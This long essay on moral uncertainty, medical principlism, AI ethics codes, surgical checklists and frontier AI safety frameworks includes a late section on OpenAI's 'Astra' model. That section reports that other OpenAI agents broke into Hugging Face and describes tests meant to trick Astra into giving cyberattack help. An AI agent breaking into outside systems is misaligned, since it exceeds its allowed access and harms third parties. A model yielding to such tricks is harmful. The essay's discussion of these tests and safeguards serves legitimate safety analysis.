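The arithmetic is the same as in a weighted sum, but the weights now have a clear meaning as degrees of belief. The difficulty is now in setting the scores. Nothing in libertarianism determines whether its scores should run up to 60 or to 120, and if they were twice as large, no lockdown would win with 38. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest using the Borda count when theories only rank the options. Weighting each theory's points by the government's confidence in it gives partial lockdown 2.3, full lockdown 2.0 and no lockdown 1.7. Any of the three policies can therefore win without a change in the government's moral beliefs.

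The main objection to the method is that moral theories lack a common scale. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the method only for theories that measure choiceworthiness in comparable units. In the release case, suppose the developer has a confidence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a Kantian theory that forbids imposing the risk without consent. At the lower of the two risks of attack considered earlier, vetted release saves a net 5,500 lives. Under this method, the developer should still withhold the model if the Kantian wrong is as bad as losing more than 8,250 lives, because 0.6 × 5,500 equals 0.4 × 8,250. But the Kantian theory provides no way to convert the wrong into a number of lives, and many Kantians would reject any attempt to do so.

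The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several attempts to construct a common scale. One uses something that both theories value, such as welfare, as the unit. This works for two theories that differ only over whether beauty also matters, but it offers little help with utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Another adjusts the scores so that each theory's verdicts are equally spread out across all possible options. The spread depends on how one counts the possible options, and there may be no principled way to count them. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests asking how much one would desire an option if a given theory were true. This puts everything on one scale, but the scale depends on the desires of whoever is deciding, and a company that stands to profit from a release may have little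 desire to avoid violating Kant's principles, even supposing they were true.

Even when theories share a common scale, an unlikely one can determine the decision if it assigns high enough stakes. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether future people count can both measure outcomes in lives. On the earlier figures, vetted release at the lower risk would lead to the loss of 5 million future lives in expectation, a tenth as many as general release. A developer that was 99% sure these losses did not count would still have to include 1% of them, or 50,000 lives, which far exceeds the 5,500 saved.

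The developer could avoid all this by following only the theory it finds most credible, but that can lead to bad decisions. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who is 49% confident that a species of animal has moral standing. It would be reckless of her to inflict massive harm on the animals for a tiny human benefit just because the opposite view is slightly more probable.

Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament as an alternative. Each theory gets delegates in an imagined parliament, in proportion to the decision maker's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision maker follows the result. Delegates need to know which issues matter most under their own theory, but they don't have to compare its values with those of other theories. With 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 Kantians, the Kantians might accept vetted release in return for a rule that the public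 must approve any riskier model.

Bargaining works best when there are many decisions to trade. If the parliament votes only on this release, the 60 utilitarians can outvote the 40 Kantians, which amounts to following the most credible theory. Delegates for a theory that absolutely forbids imposing risks without consent also have little to offer in a bargain. Someone also has to choose the parliament's voting rules, which may affect the result as much as they did in the vote among principles.

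People can be uncertain about these methods too, so they may need a further method for choosing among them. Some philosophers think this regress defeats the approach. Others think that accounting for some of one's uncertainty is still better than accounting for none.

Van de Poel has a more practical objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness. A government that closes schools should give the public a moral reason, and a total of 31 against 26 does not provide one. The winning option may not be the best according to any of the three theories, so the government might be unable to defend its policy by appealing to any of them. He recommends something like reflective equilibrium, with moral uncertainty as one consideration among others. An AI developer who did this would again be relying on the kind of judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

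## Do people decide by the principles they endorse?

Principles matter only if they affect what people decide. Someone could sincerely endorse all four principles and still decide on other grounds. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) looked for a link between the principles that 94 first-year psychology students in Australia endorsed and how they judged cases.

### Weights that predicted nothing

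The students first read four medical cases. In one, a child of Jehovah's Witnesses needs a blood transfusion. In another, a doctor has a right to keep his own affairs confidential, but doing so might harm his patients. The students rated how ethical the action in each case was and said whether they would do the same.

The students then compared principles in pairs, without considering a particular case. Page used six principles because she counted confidentiality and truth-telling separately from respect for autonomy. For each of the 15 pairs, students chose the more important principle and rated how much more important it was on a scale from 1 to 9. Page converted each student's answers into weights that add up to 1. Nonmaleficence had the highest average weight, 0.25, and truth-telling the lowest, 0.12. The other four were at 0.15 or 0.16. Students differed a lot, and one student's answers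 gave a weight of 0.47 for confidentiality and only 0.07 for nonmaleficence.

If the students had applied these weights to the cases, those who cared most about confidentiality should have judged the case about the doctor differently from those who cared least, but the correlation between that weight and their judgments was only 0.07. None of the 24 correlations Page calculated between the six weights and judgments of the four cases was statistically significant. She concluded that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly when they decide.

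That conclusion is too strong. With 94 students, a correlation had to reach about 0.2 to count as significant, so Page could easily have missed a weak link. The students' comparisons were also about three times as inconsistent as the recommended limit, which makes any link harder to detect.

A bigger problem is that principlists let a principle's weight vary from case to case, so they would not expect general weights to predict much. A student might rank truth-telling low in the abstract and still find it decisive when a lie would ruin someone's life. Page acknowledges that a case's details may "re-weight" the principles. She cites a study of Israeli social workers by Landau and Osmo, in which 45% rated protecting life as the most important principle but applied their principles in no consistent pattern across cases.

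These results therefore count against the idea that people use a fixed formula, but they don't settle whether people balance principles in each case. Asking people how much weight they give each principle in a particular case would test this more directly, although they might choose weights to fit a verdict they had already reached.

### Showing developers a code

Page measured principles that people already held. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) instead tested whether giving people a code changed their decisions. The code came from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

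All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly chose about half to hear that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others heard only that it was based on strong ethical standards. For each of 11 vignettes, everyone then chose one of two actions or "unsure". In one vignette, developers could copy data onto a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Of the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code.

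The researchers found no significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at the material did not change the result.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because each group of professionals had only about 50 people. On a vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of those who saw the code chose one option, compared with 59% of those who didn't. A gap that size can easily arise by chance in such small groups, but it would matter if it were real. The comparison group also received a vaguer ethical reminder. And the researchers recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a manager waiting for an answer.

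Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, nevertheless summarised the main finding of McNamara and colleagues' experiment as that codes are almost completely ineffective and do not change the behaviour of technology professionals. The experiment did not measure behaviour, and it tested only one code, which participants had just read. McNamara and colleagues also list six earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have directly repeated McNamara and colleagues' experiment. It is good evidence that briefly reading a code does not greatly change what developers say they would do, but weak evidence about codes that a company teaches and enforces.

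One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. This incidental result may interest casuists, because remembering a notorious case may influence people more than reading a rule. But the researchers did not choose at random which students knew the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

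### How AI practitioners use principles

According to *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), few studies investigate how AI practitioners resolve ethical problems in practice. The most recent evidence comes from *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, for which Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. This group is useful to study because nearly everyone in it is committed to the same moral cause, so indifference is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

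The interviewees used the same words for their principles but understood them very differently. One interviewee's organisation had built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation. The team assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not record internet addresses and has a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee, who gathers intelligence from the dark web, took privacy to mean little more than keeping the collected data secure, and was willing to exploit personal data to find victims. The two had specified the principle of privacy in ways that would conflict if they ever had to design a system together.

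Agreeing on a specification would not have been enough either. One researcher developing a tool to detect forced labour at sea thought that responsible development required spending time with the people the tool would affect. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts for this, and the prototype remained unfinished. A technology developer thought that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied a technology, not whoever built it.

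But principles sometimes changed a product. A team designing a tool for workers considered collecting photographs to distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided the risk of harm to workers was too great and left photographs out. The developers weighed a benefit against a harm and could explain the result, much as Beauchamp and Childress would want.

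Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and did not watch them work, so the interviewees may have described their reasons as neater than they were. The interviews give some evidence of how a shared principle can lead to different decisions, but 14 people are too few to show how common any of these patterns is.

Much more data exists on a checklist that AI researchers complete when they submit papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted at a major 2025 conference on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Researchers answer the checklist's 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They answered "yes" much more often to questions about their experiments than to those about risks or the treatment of human participants.

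The headline finding, that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, is harsher than the answers justify. The question was whether the paper discussed any risks, and only 223 of the 1,809 main-track papers seem to have answered "no". Most of the rest of the 53% presumably chose "not applicable". That could be fair for a paper on the mathematics of grammar, but it is hard to believe of nearly half the papers at a conference on language technology.

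The evidence of carelessness is clearer. In 281 of the main-track papers (15.5%), the checklist answers contradicted each other, though the abstract gives a lower figure, 6% of all checklists. For instance, some authors said they had not used or created any datasets or software, then said they had documented them. When authors had to explain a "no", they wrote ten words or fewer 45% of the time, and sometimes nothing. Word counts are a crude measure of effort, though, because a short explanation can be a good one.

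Authors also have a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This doesn't show that the form is useless, because there is no comparison group of authors who didn't have to complete it, and such authors might have discussed risks even less.

### Checklists in surgery

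Procedural checklists have a much better record, at least in their most famous trial. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams confirmed the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the room. Deaths fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied afterwards.

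From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined over 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals and found no significant change in deaths or complications. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Groups started using the checklist at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison.

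| Hospitals | Design | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, in eight countries | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| 101, in Ontario | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Two, in Norway | Randomised starting times | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |

How hospitals introduced the checklist is a likelier explanation for the first two studies' different results than the lack of a control group, which cannot explain the difference because both studies lacked one. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader and the support of its administration. Staff received training, and the researchers told each leader where the hospital was falling short. In Ontario, hospitals adopted the checklist because the government was going to publish their figures. Nearly all ran some educational programme,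 but the province did not require formal team training.

Hospitals may also have ticked boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, summarises an editorial by the Harvard physician Lucian Leape, who was sceptical of such figures. Elsewhere, people who checked found much lower figures. At one Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had left the form blank in 38% of emergency operations.

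The patients differed too. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with roughly 10% in the eight hospitals, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The Ontario result is compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

Although the checklist is famous, it is not certain how it works. Across the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which probably prevented infections. But at one hospital, staff were already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings may have helped, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied.

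### Known steps and open questions

Surgeons generally agree that a patient who needs antibiotics should get them shortly before the incision. When that does not happen, it is usually because someone forgot or the hospital's routine makes it difficult. A procedural checklist helps people do what they already know to be right, whereas the four principles are supposed to help a doctor who does not know what is right. So neither the fall in deaths in the eight hospitals nor Ontario's disappointing result is evidence about whether a list of principles improves decisions.

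In the release case, a procedural checklist could help a developer. Staff could confirm that outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model, that someone had verified each vetted user's identity, and that the files were secure against theft. But they could complete every item honestly and still disagree about whether the medical benefits justified the remaining risk.

Principles can also serve as reminders, even if critics are right that they are only a checklist. Page describes a Toronto study in which medical students read cases and listed the ethical issues they noticed. Their answers were often narrow and tended to be of the same type. A list that includes justice might prompt a developer preoccupied with terrorism to consider how vetting would affect small laboratories. Researchers could test this by giving the list to half of a group and counting the issues each person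 raises.

It is much harder to test whether a list or a theory leads people to better decisions. None of these studies examines whether training in a unifying theory improves decisions, or compares people who have learned to specify and balance principles with people who have not. Researchers could randomly assign members of ethics committees to study utilitarianism, principlism or neither, and give them all the same cases, but they would still need a way to score the answers. Surgeons can count deaths, but utilitarians and their critics disagree about the right answer to the anthrax vaccine case. Members who studied utilitarianism might agree with one another more often but still all be wrong.

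Researchers could still measure some less controversial things, such as whether people reach the same verdict when only the patient's name changes, or when the company seeking approval is a competitor rather than their employer. People using a unifying theory might do well on such a test, because the theory specifies which differences between cases to ignore.

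## Do principles from medicine work for AI developers?

AI ethics adopted the medical model in the late 2010s, when companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing lists of principles for AI. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six prominent lists and found that their 47 principles fitted under the four principles of bioethics and one addition, explicability, which covers both how an AI system works and who is responsible for it. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a set of five principles, and in 2019 a European Commission expert group adopted a similar list without beneficence.

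The medical principles did not carry over to AI exactly. In medicine, respect for autonomy mostly concerns consent to treatment, whereas in the AI lists it often meant that people keep control over which decisions they hand to machines. Floridi and Cowls also asked whether "we" are the patient or the doctor, and answered that it depends on who "we" are, because a small fraction of humanity develops a technology that changes almost everyone's life.

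Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, nonmaleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence appeared in 41 and autonomy in 34, so two of the four medical principles were each missing from more than half the documents. Wording may partly explain these lower counts. Canca (2020) classes consent, privacy and transparency as instrumental principles, which people value because they protect things such as autonomy, so a company that promises privacy may be protecting autonomy without using the word.

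Jobin and colleagues counted how many documents mention each principle and inferred that the AI community puts preventing harm ahead of doing good. The counts cannot show this, because a document can mention a principle and give it little weight. More usefully, they found that the documents left it unclear which principles had priority and how to resolve conflicts. For example, a developer may need more personal data to make a system less biased, while people want more control over their data.

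Since then, according to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), developers have set up "responsible AI" and "AI safety" programmes to put ethics into practice through risk management, standard tests and incident reports.

### Mittelstadt's four differences

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted early on that principles would do for AI what they had done for medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he identified four differences between the two fields. One concerns fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in someone else's interests.

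| | Medicine | AI development in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and duties | Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have fiduciary duties to them | Developers, users and the people affected want different things, and companies' fiduciary duties are to shareholders |
| History and norms | Professional bodies have revised detailed codes over many years, often after scandals | Codes are short and abstract, and developers come from many disciplines |
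| Methods | Ethics committees, professional boards and hospital policies turn principles into rules | Researchers have tried most methods only in universities |
| Accountability | Patients can sue, and a negligent doctor can lose her licence | Professional societies can expel a member, who can go on working |

Some of these differences are problems for principles themselves. Others show only that AI lacks the institutions that medicine built around its principles.

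### Aims and duties

Developers still face commercial pressure. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites surveys in which developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to focus on performance and innovation. The legal position has changed a little, because Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so it is much weaker than a doctor's duty to a patient.

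A shared aim would help less than Mittelstadt suggests. The anti-trafficking workers Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed had one, but their field contains very different views of the problem. Some organisations treat trafficking as a crime to prove, some as a harm to protect people from, and some as a legal risk for companies to manage. Features that developers treat as signs of trafficking in escort advertisements also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A tool that flags these features may find victims but may also expose people who are not victims to the police. Colleagues who want to end trafficking can still disagree about how many such mistakes to accept.

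Medicine's principles also came partly from a setting where people didn't share aims. The US commission wrote the Belmont Report for researchers, who want knowledge and whose subjects may gain nothing. This conflict of interest was a reason to have principles and review boards that could stop a study. The first difference is therefore mainly about institutions. In the release case, the patients who need the model and the public who might suffer an attack are not the developer's clients, and someone has to represent both groups.

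### History and norms

AI developers still have little shared training in ethics. *Beyond the Algorithm* cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries. Respondents widely recognised principles such as transparency and privacy, but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

However, a long professional history does not guarantee good norms. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, long before the Tuskegee study began. That code required doctors to maximise benefits to patients and minimise harms, with a paternalistic view of both. Mittelstadt himself describes principlism as a correction to the older tradition.

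Developers can also borrow norms from the fields in which people use their products. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, criticises AI ethicists for treating AI as a new moral domain when those fields already have tested norms. Some companies that offered mental health chatbots shared users' sensitive data for targeted marketing. Therapists' confidentiality rules already give grounds to object to this, so no new principle of AI ethics is needed. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that work on AI ethics has neglected the distinctive ethics of professions such as medicine, law and teaching.

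Borrowing norms from another field works best for a product with one purpose. A general-purpose model is used in many fields, and their norms can conflict. Medical researchers want to share their tools widely, while people who guard against biological attacks want to restrict dangerous ones. A developer that consulted both fields about the release case would still face the conflict it was trying to resolve.

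### Methods

Mittelstadt's third difference bears most directly on principles. He argues that agreement on a principle such as fairness does not justify the rules people derive from it, because each step from principle to rule involves a new moral choice. This is correct, but it also applies to medicine. The two doctors in the transfusion case agreed on beneficence but specified it in incompatible ways.

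Medicine has people with the authority to settle such disagreements for practical purposes. Mittelstadt notes that hospital policies and precedents guide clinical decisions, and that high-level principles rarely feature in them explicitly. Calling these methods "proven" overstates the evidence, since nobody seems to have shown that they lead to morally better decisions.

AI developers have many more tools than in 2019, but little evidence about how well they work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of such tools, reports that empirically proven methods are still lacking. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, finds that existing technical approaches are too narrow to address the systemic barriers to responsible AI. For example, an engineer can use a fairness metric to find that a system rejects more women than men, but she may not have the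 authority to delay the product.

*From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes that an independent ethics board, with members from several groups, interpret principles for military AI. This proposal copies an institution from medicine as well as its principles. A similar board could decide what fairness requires of a developer's vetting scheme, as long as the developer had to follow its decision.

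### Accountability

The fourth difference is institutional, and it may be the most important in practice. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct unless organisations built it into their culture and enforced it. This would help explain why showing developers the ACM code made so little difference in McNamara and colleagues' experiment.

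The law has changed more on this point than on the other three. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose models and allows fines. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, which partly addresses Mittelstadt's worry that whistleblowers face serious personal consequences. But few companies with AI principles define who is responsible for putting them into practice, according to *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

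Neither law licenses individual developers, so a developer cannot lose a licence as a doctor can. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems. But by his own account, large teams work on each system and a problem can rarely be traced to one person, which is a reason not to rely on licensing. He also suggested that AI ethics should examine businesses as well as individuals. This fits the release case better, because a company decides whether to release a model.

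### Conflicts between AI principles

Better institutions would still need some way to decide between principles. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues drew on bioethics in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* to argue that principles are often too broad to guide practice. They wanted the field to study the tensions that arise when people try to apply principles. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, which announced a related report, gives an example of such a tension, in which automation makes life more convenient but may undermine people's dignity and self-actualisation.

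Naming a conflict between two values makes it harder for a company to endorse both and leave the choice to whichever engineer first faces it. It can also show that the conflict is partly avoidable. For example, restricted release is fairer to small laboratories if they get help with vetting. When the conflict remains, the company knows which choice it faces but still needs a way to make it.

In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) considered five ways to resolve trade-offs between values. The crudest is to pick one dominant value and ignore the rest. Three others are to analyse risks, to map how each design choice affects each value, and to calculate weighted scores. The fifth is principlism, including Beauchamp and Childress's six conditions for infringing one norm to follow another.

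One of their examples is a bank that wants to check customers' identity. In their illustrative figures, using face images as well as voice recordings makes the system 10% more accurate, but the bank must collect more personal data. Under the six conditions, the developers should find out whether the images would prevent fraud and whether a less intrusive check would work as well. If they go ahead, they should collect as little data as possible, protect it, and make sure the system treats all customers impartially.

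The developers also need a good reason to put security ahead of privacy, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that different developers may base that reason on different theories. Suppose using the images would protect 1,000 customers a year from fraud but lock out 50 whose faces the system fails to recognise. A consequentialist would approve their use unless being locked out was more than 20 times as bad as being defrauded. Another developer might follow maximin, the rule of choosing what is best for whoever is worst off. If the bank refunds stolen money, the customers locked out of their accounts may be the worst off, in which case she would reject the images.

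Both developers could sincerely believe that they had met all six conditions. The condition on alternatives might help by prompting them to offer those 50 customers another way to log in. If no alternative exists, they will build different systems. Sanderson and colleagues reached this conclusion by argument and did not observe developers using the conditions, so how often developers would diverge in this way is unknown. They recommend that developers look for tensions early, then justify and document their choices. Documentation does not guarantee that the reasons are good, but it lets other people challenge them.

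### Should developers specify principles or move beyond them?

The most detailed recent defence of specification concerns chatbots that present themselves as caring companions. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) reply to Mittelstadt that the vagueness of principles is a reason to specify them rather than abandon them. They reject a blanket ban on emotional conversation because some isolated people benefit from such conversation. They also reject relying only on special rules for listed groups, such as teenagers and people with a psychiatric diagnosis, because a list misses the healthy adult who has just lost his job, and it labels people as vulnerable who may need no protection.

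Xu and colleagues instead specify seven principles, including the four from medicine, for five kinds of situation. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his neighbours are plotting against him. Agreeing may strengthen a delusion, and refusing to talk may leave him alone with it. Their norm for such cases is to acknowledge the person's experience without elaborating a belief that the chatbot cannot verify. This improves on "do no harm" because a company could train a model to follow the norm and test whether it does.

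Specification suits chatbots because similar conversations recur. Developers decide on major releases much less often, and a norm written for the last model may not fit the abilities of the next one. Even for chatbots, some principles still have to be balanced against each other. When a user has a long-term illness, Xu and colleagues leave it to judgement in context how to weigh physical safety against autonomy and privacy. They also acknowledge that putting honesty above user satisfaction conflicts with companies' incentive to keep people talking, and specification does not remove that incentive.

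Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, urge software engineers to go beyond principlism. They make the common objection that nothing ranks the principles, and add that relying on principles neglects traditions such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. The second objection is odd, since Beauchamp and Childress drew on roughly those two traditions.

Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophy papers about AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks such as writing and submitting code with some independence. The most prominent concerns in these papers echoed the principles Jobin and colleagues had found in 2019. The practical advice is more original. An agent that adds a feature to an app may also settle how long the app keeps users' data, and nobody may notice because this looks like a technical detail. Cheong and colleagues therefore advise teams to list the choices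 an agent must refer to a person. That is sensible, but the person still needs principles or a theory to decide how long to keep the data. Cheong and colleagues say that nobody has tested their recommendations with software teams. It is also unknown whether agents follow the ethical instructions that developers already write into their configuration files.

Harris and Dubljević (2025) support pluralism in *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review that traces a shift in AI ethics from single theories towards frameworks with several basic values. One of their reasons is that pluralism guards against reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure it was trained to maximise without doing what its designers wanted. This is a good reason not to train a system on one crude measure of success, but a much weaker reason to think that morality has several basic principles.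 A utilitarian could hold that well-being is the only basic standard and still use several measures, on the grounds that any single one is a poor guide to well-being.

In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) question an assumption most of these writers share, that principles come first and developers then have to bridge a gap to practice. They studied three startups that were actively working on their principles and found that principles and practices developed together, and that values changed with time and circumstances. Three companies that were already trying hard cannot represent the industry, but the finding is plausible and resembles reflective equilibrium. A company that discovers a flaw in its principles should change them, but it is hard for outsiders to tell such a correction from a change that merely suits the company.

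### Google changes its list

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Alongside general aims such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, the company listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

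In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. The new version commits the company to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says that Google will develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The 2018 version already contained a similar test for projects with a material risk of harm. An employee could tell from the old list that a project to guide missiles was forbidden, but the answer now depends on how managers weigh the project's benefits and risks.

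Google was not necessarily wrong to withdraw its pledge on weapons. Two senior executives defended the decision by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Someone who thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves could cite beneficence to justify the change, while a pacifist could cite nonmaleficence to condemn it. But the change also opened up a market to Google, which is a reason to want an independent check on its judgement. Google needed no one else's approval to withdraw the pledge, whereas a hospital that stopped asking for consent would face regulators and lawsuits.

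## What moral principles do frontier safety frameworks contain?

Google's AI Principles apply to all its AI work. The company also has a longer, more technical document, the Frontier Safety Framework, for severe risks from its most capable models, and other developers have published similar ones. These documents consist mostly of tests, safeguards and decision rules. They contain very little explicit ethics, so readers have to infer their moral principles from what the rules require.

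### From threat model to decision

A developer writing a frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. The developer then decides what level of ability would make that harm possible, tests its models for that ability, adds safeguards if necessary, and decides whether to proceed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify,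 each with a High and a Critical threshold: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, which mark the points where a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The table simplifies the two companies' thresholds.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels |
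|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm at severe scale (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm at severe scale |
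| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research | Substantially accelerates AI progress or, at a higher level, can do the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost |
| Manipulation | None | None | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm at severe scale (exploratory) |

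A test that underestimates a model's abilities can make it seem safer than it is, so companies try to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it extra tools and computing power. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level of capability.

There are two main kinds of safeguard. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Deployment safeguards make a released model harder to misuse. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities.

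At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level, staff normally have to write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use). An internal governance body must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model.

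### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It did this partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

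OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, and four days later its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release. As part of its evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Monitoring systems might catch some of the rest, but OpenAI did not explain what refusal rate would have been too low.

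OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, with access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. The developer in the release case could try the same compromise, releasing the model for most purposes but giving only vetted users access to the dangerous abilities. This would work only if the developer could separate those abilities from the rest, which may be hard in biology, where the same knowledge can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon.

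OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development or release. But it still used the thresholds from April 2025. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's November assessment, which rates two newer models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

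### Twelve frameworks compared

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025 and identifies nine common elements.

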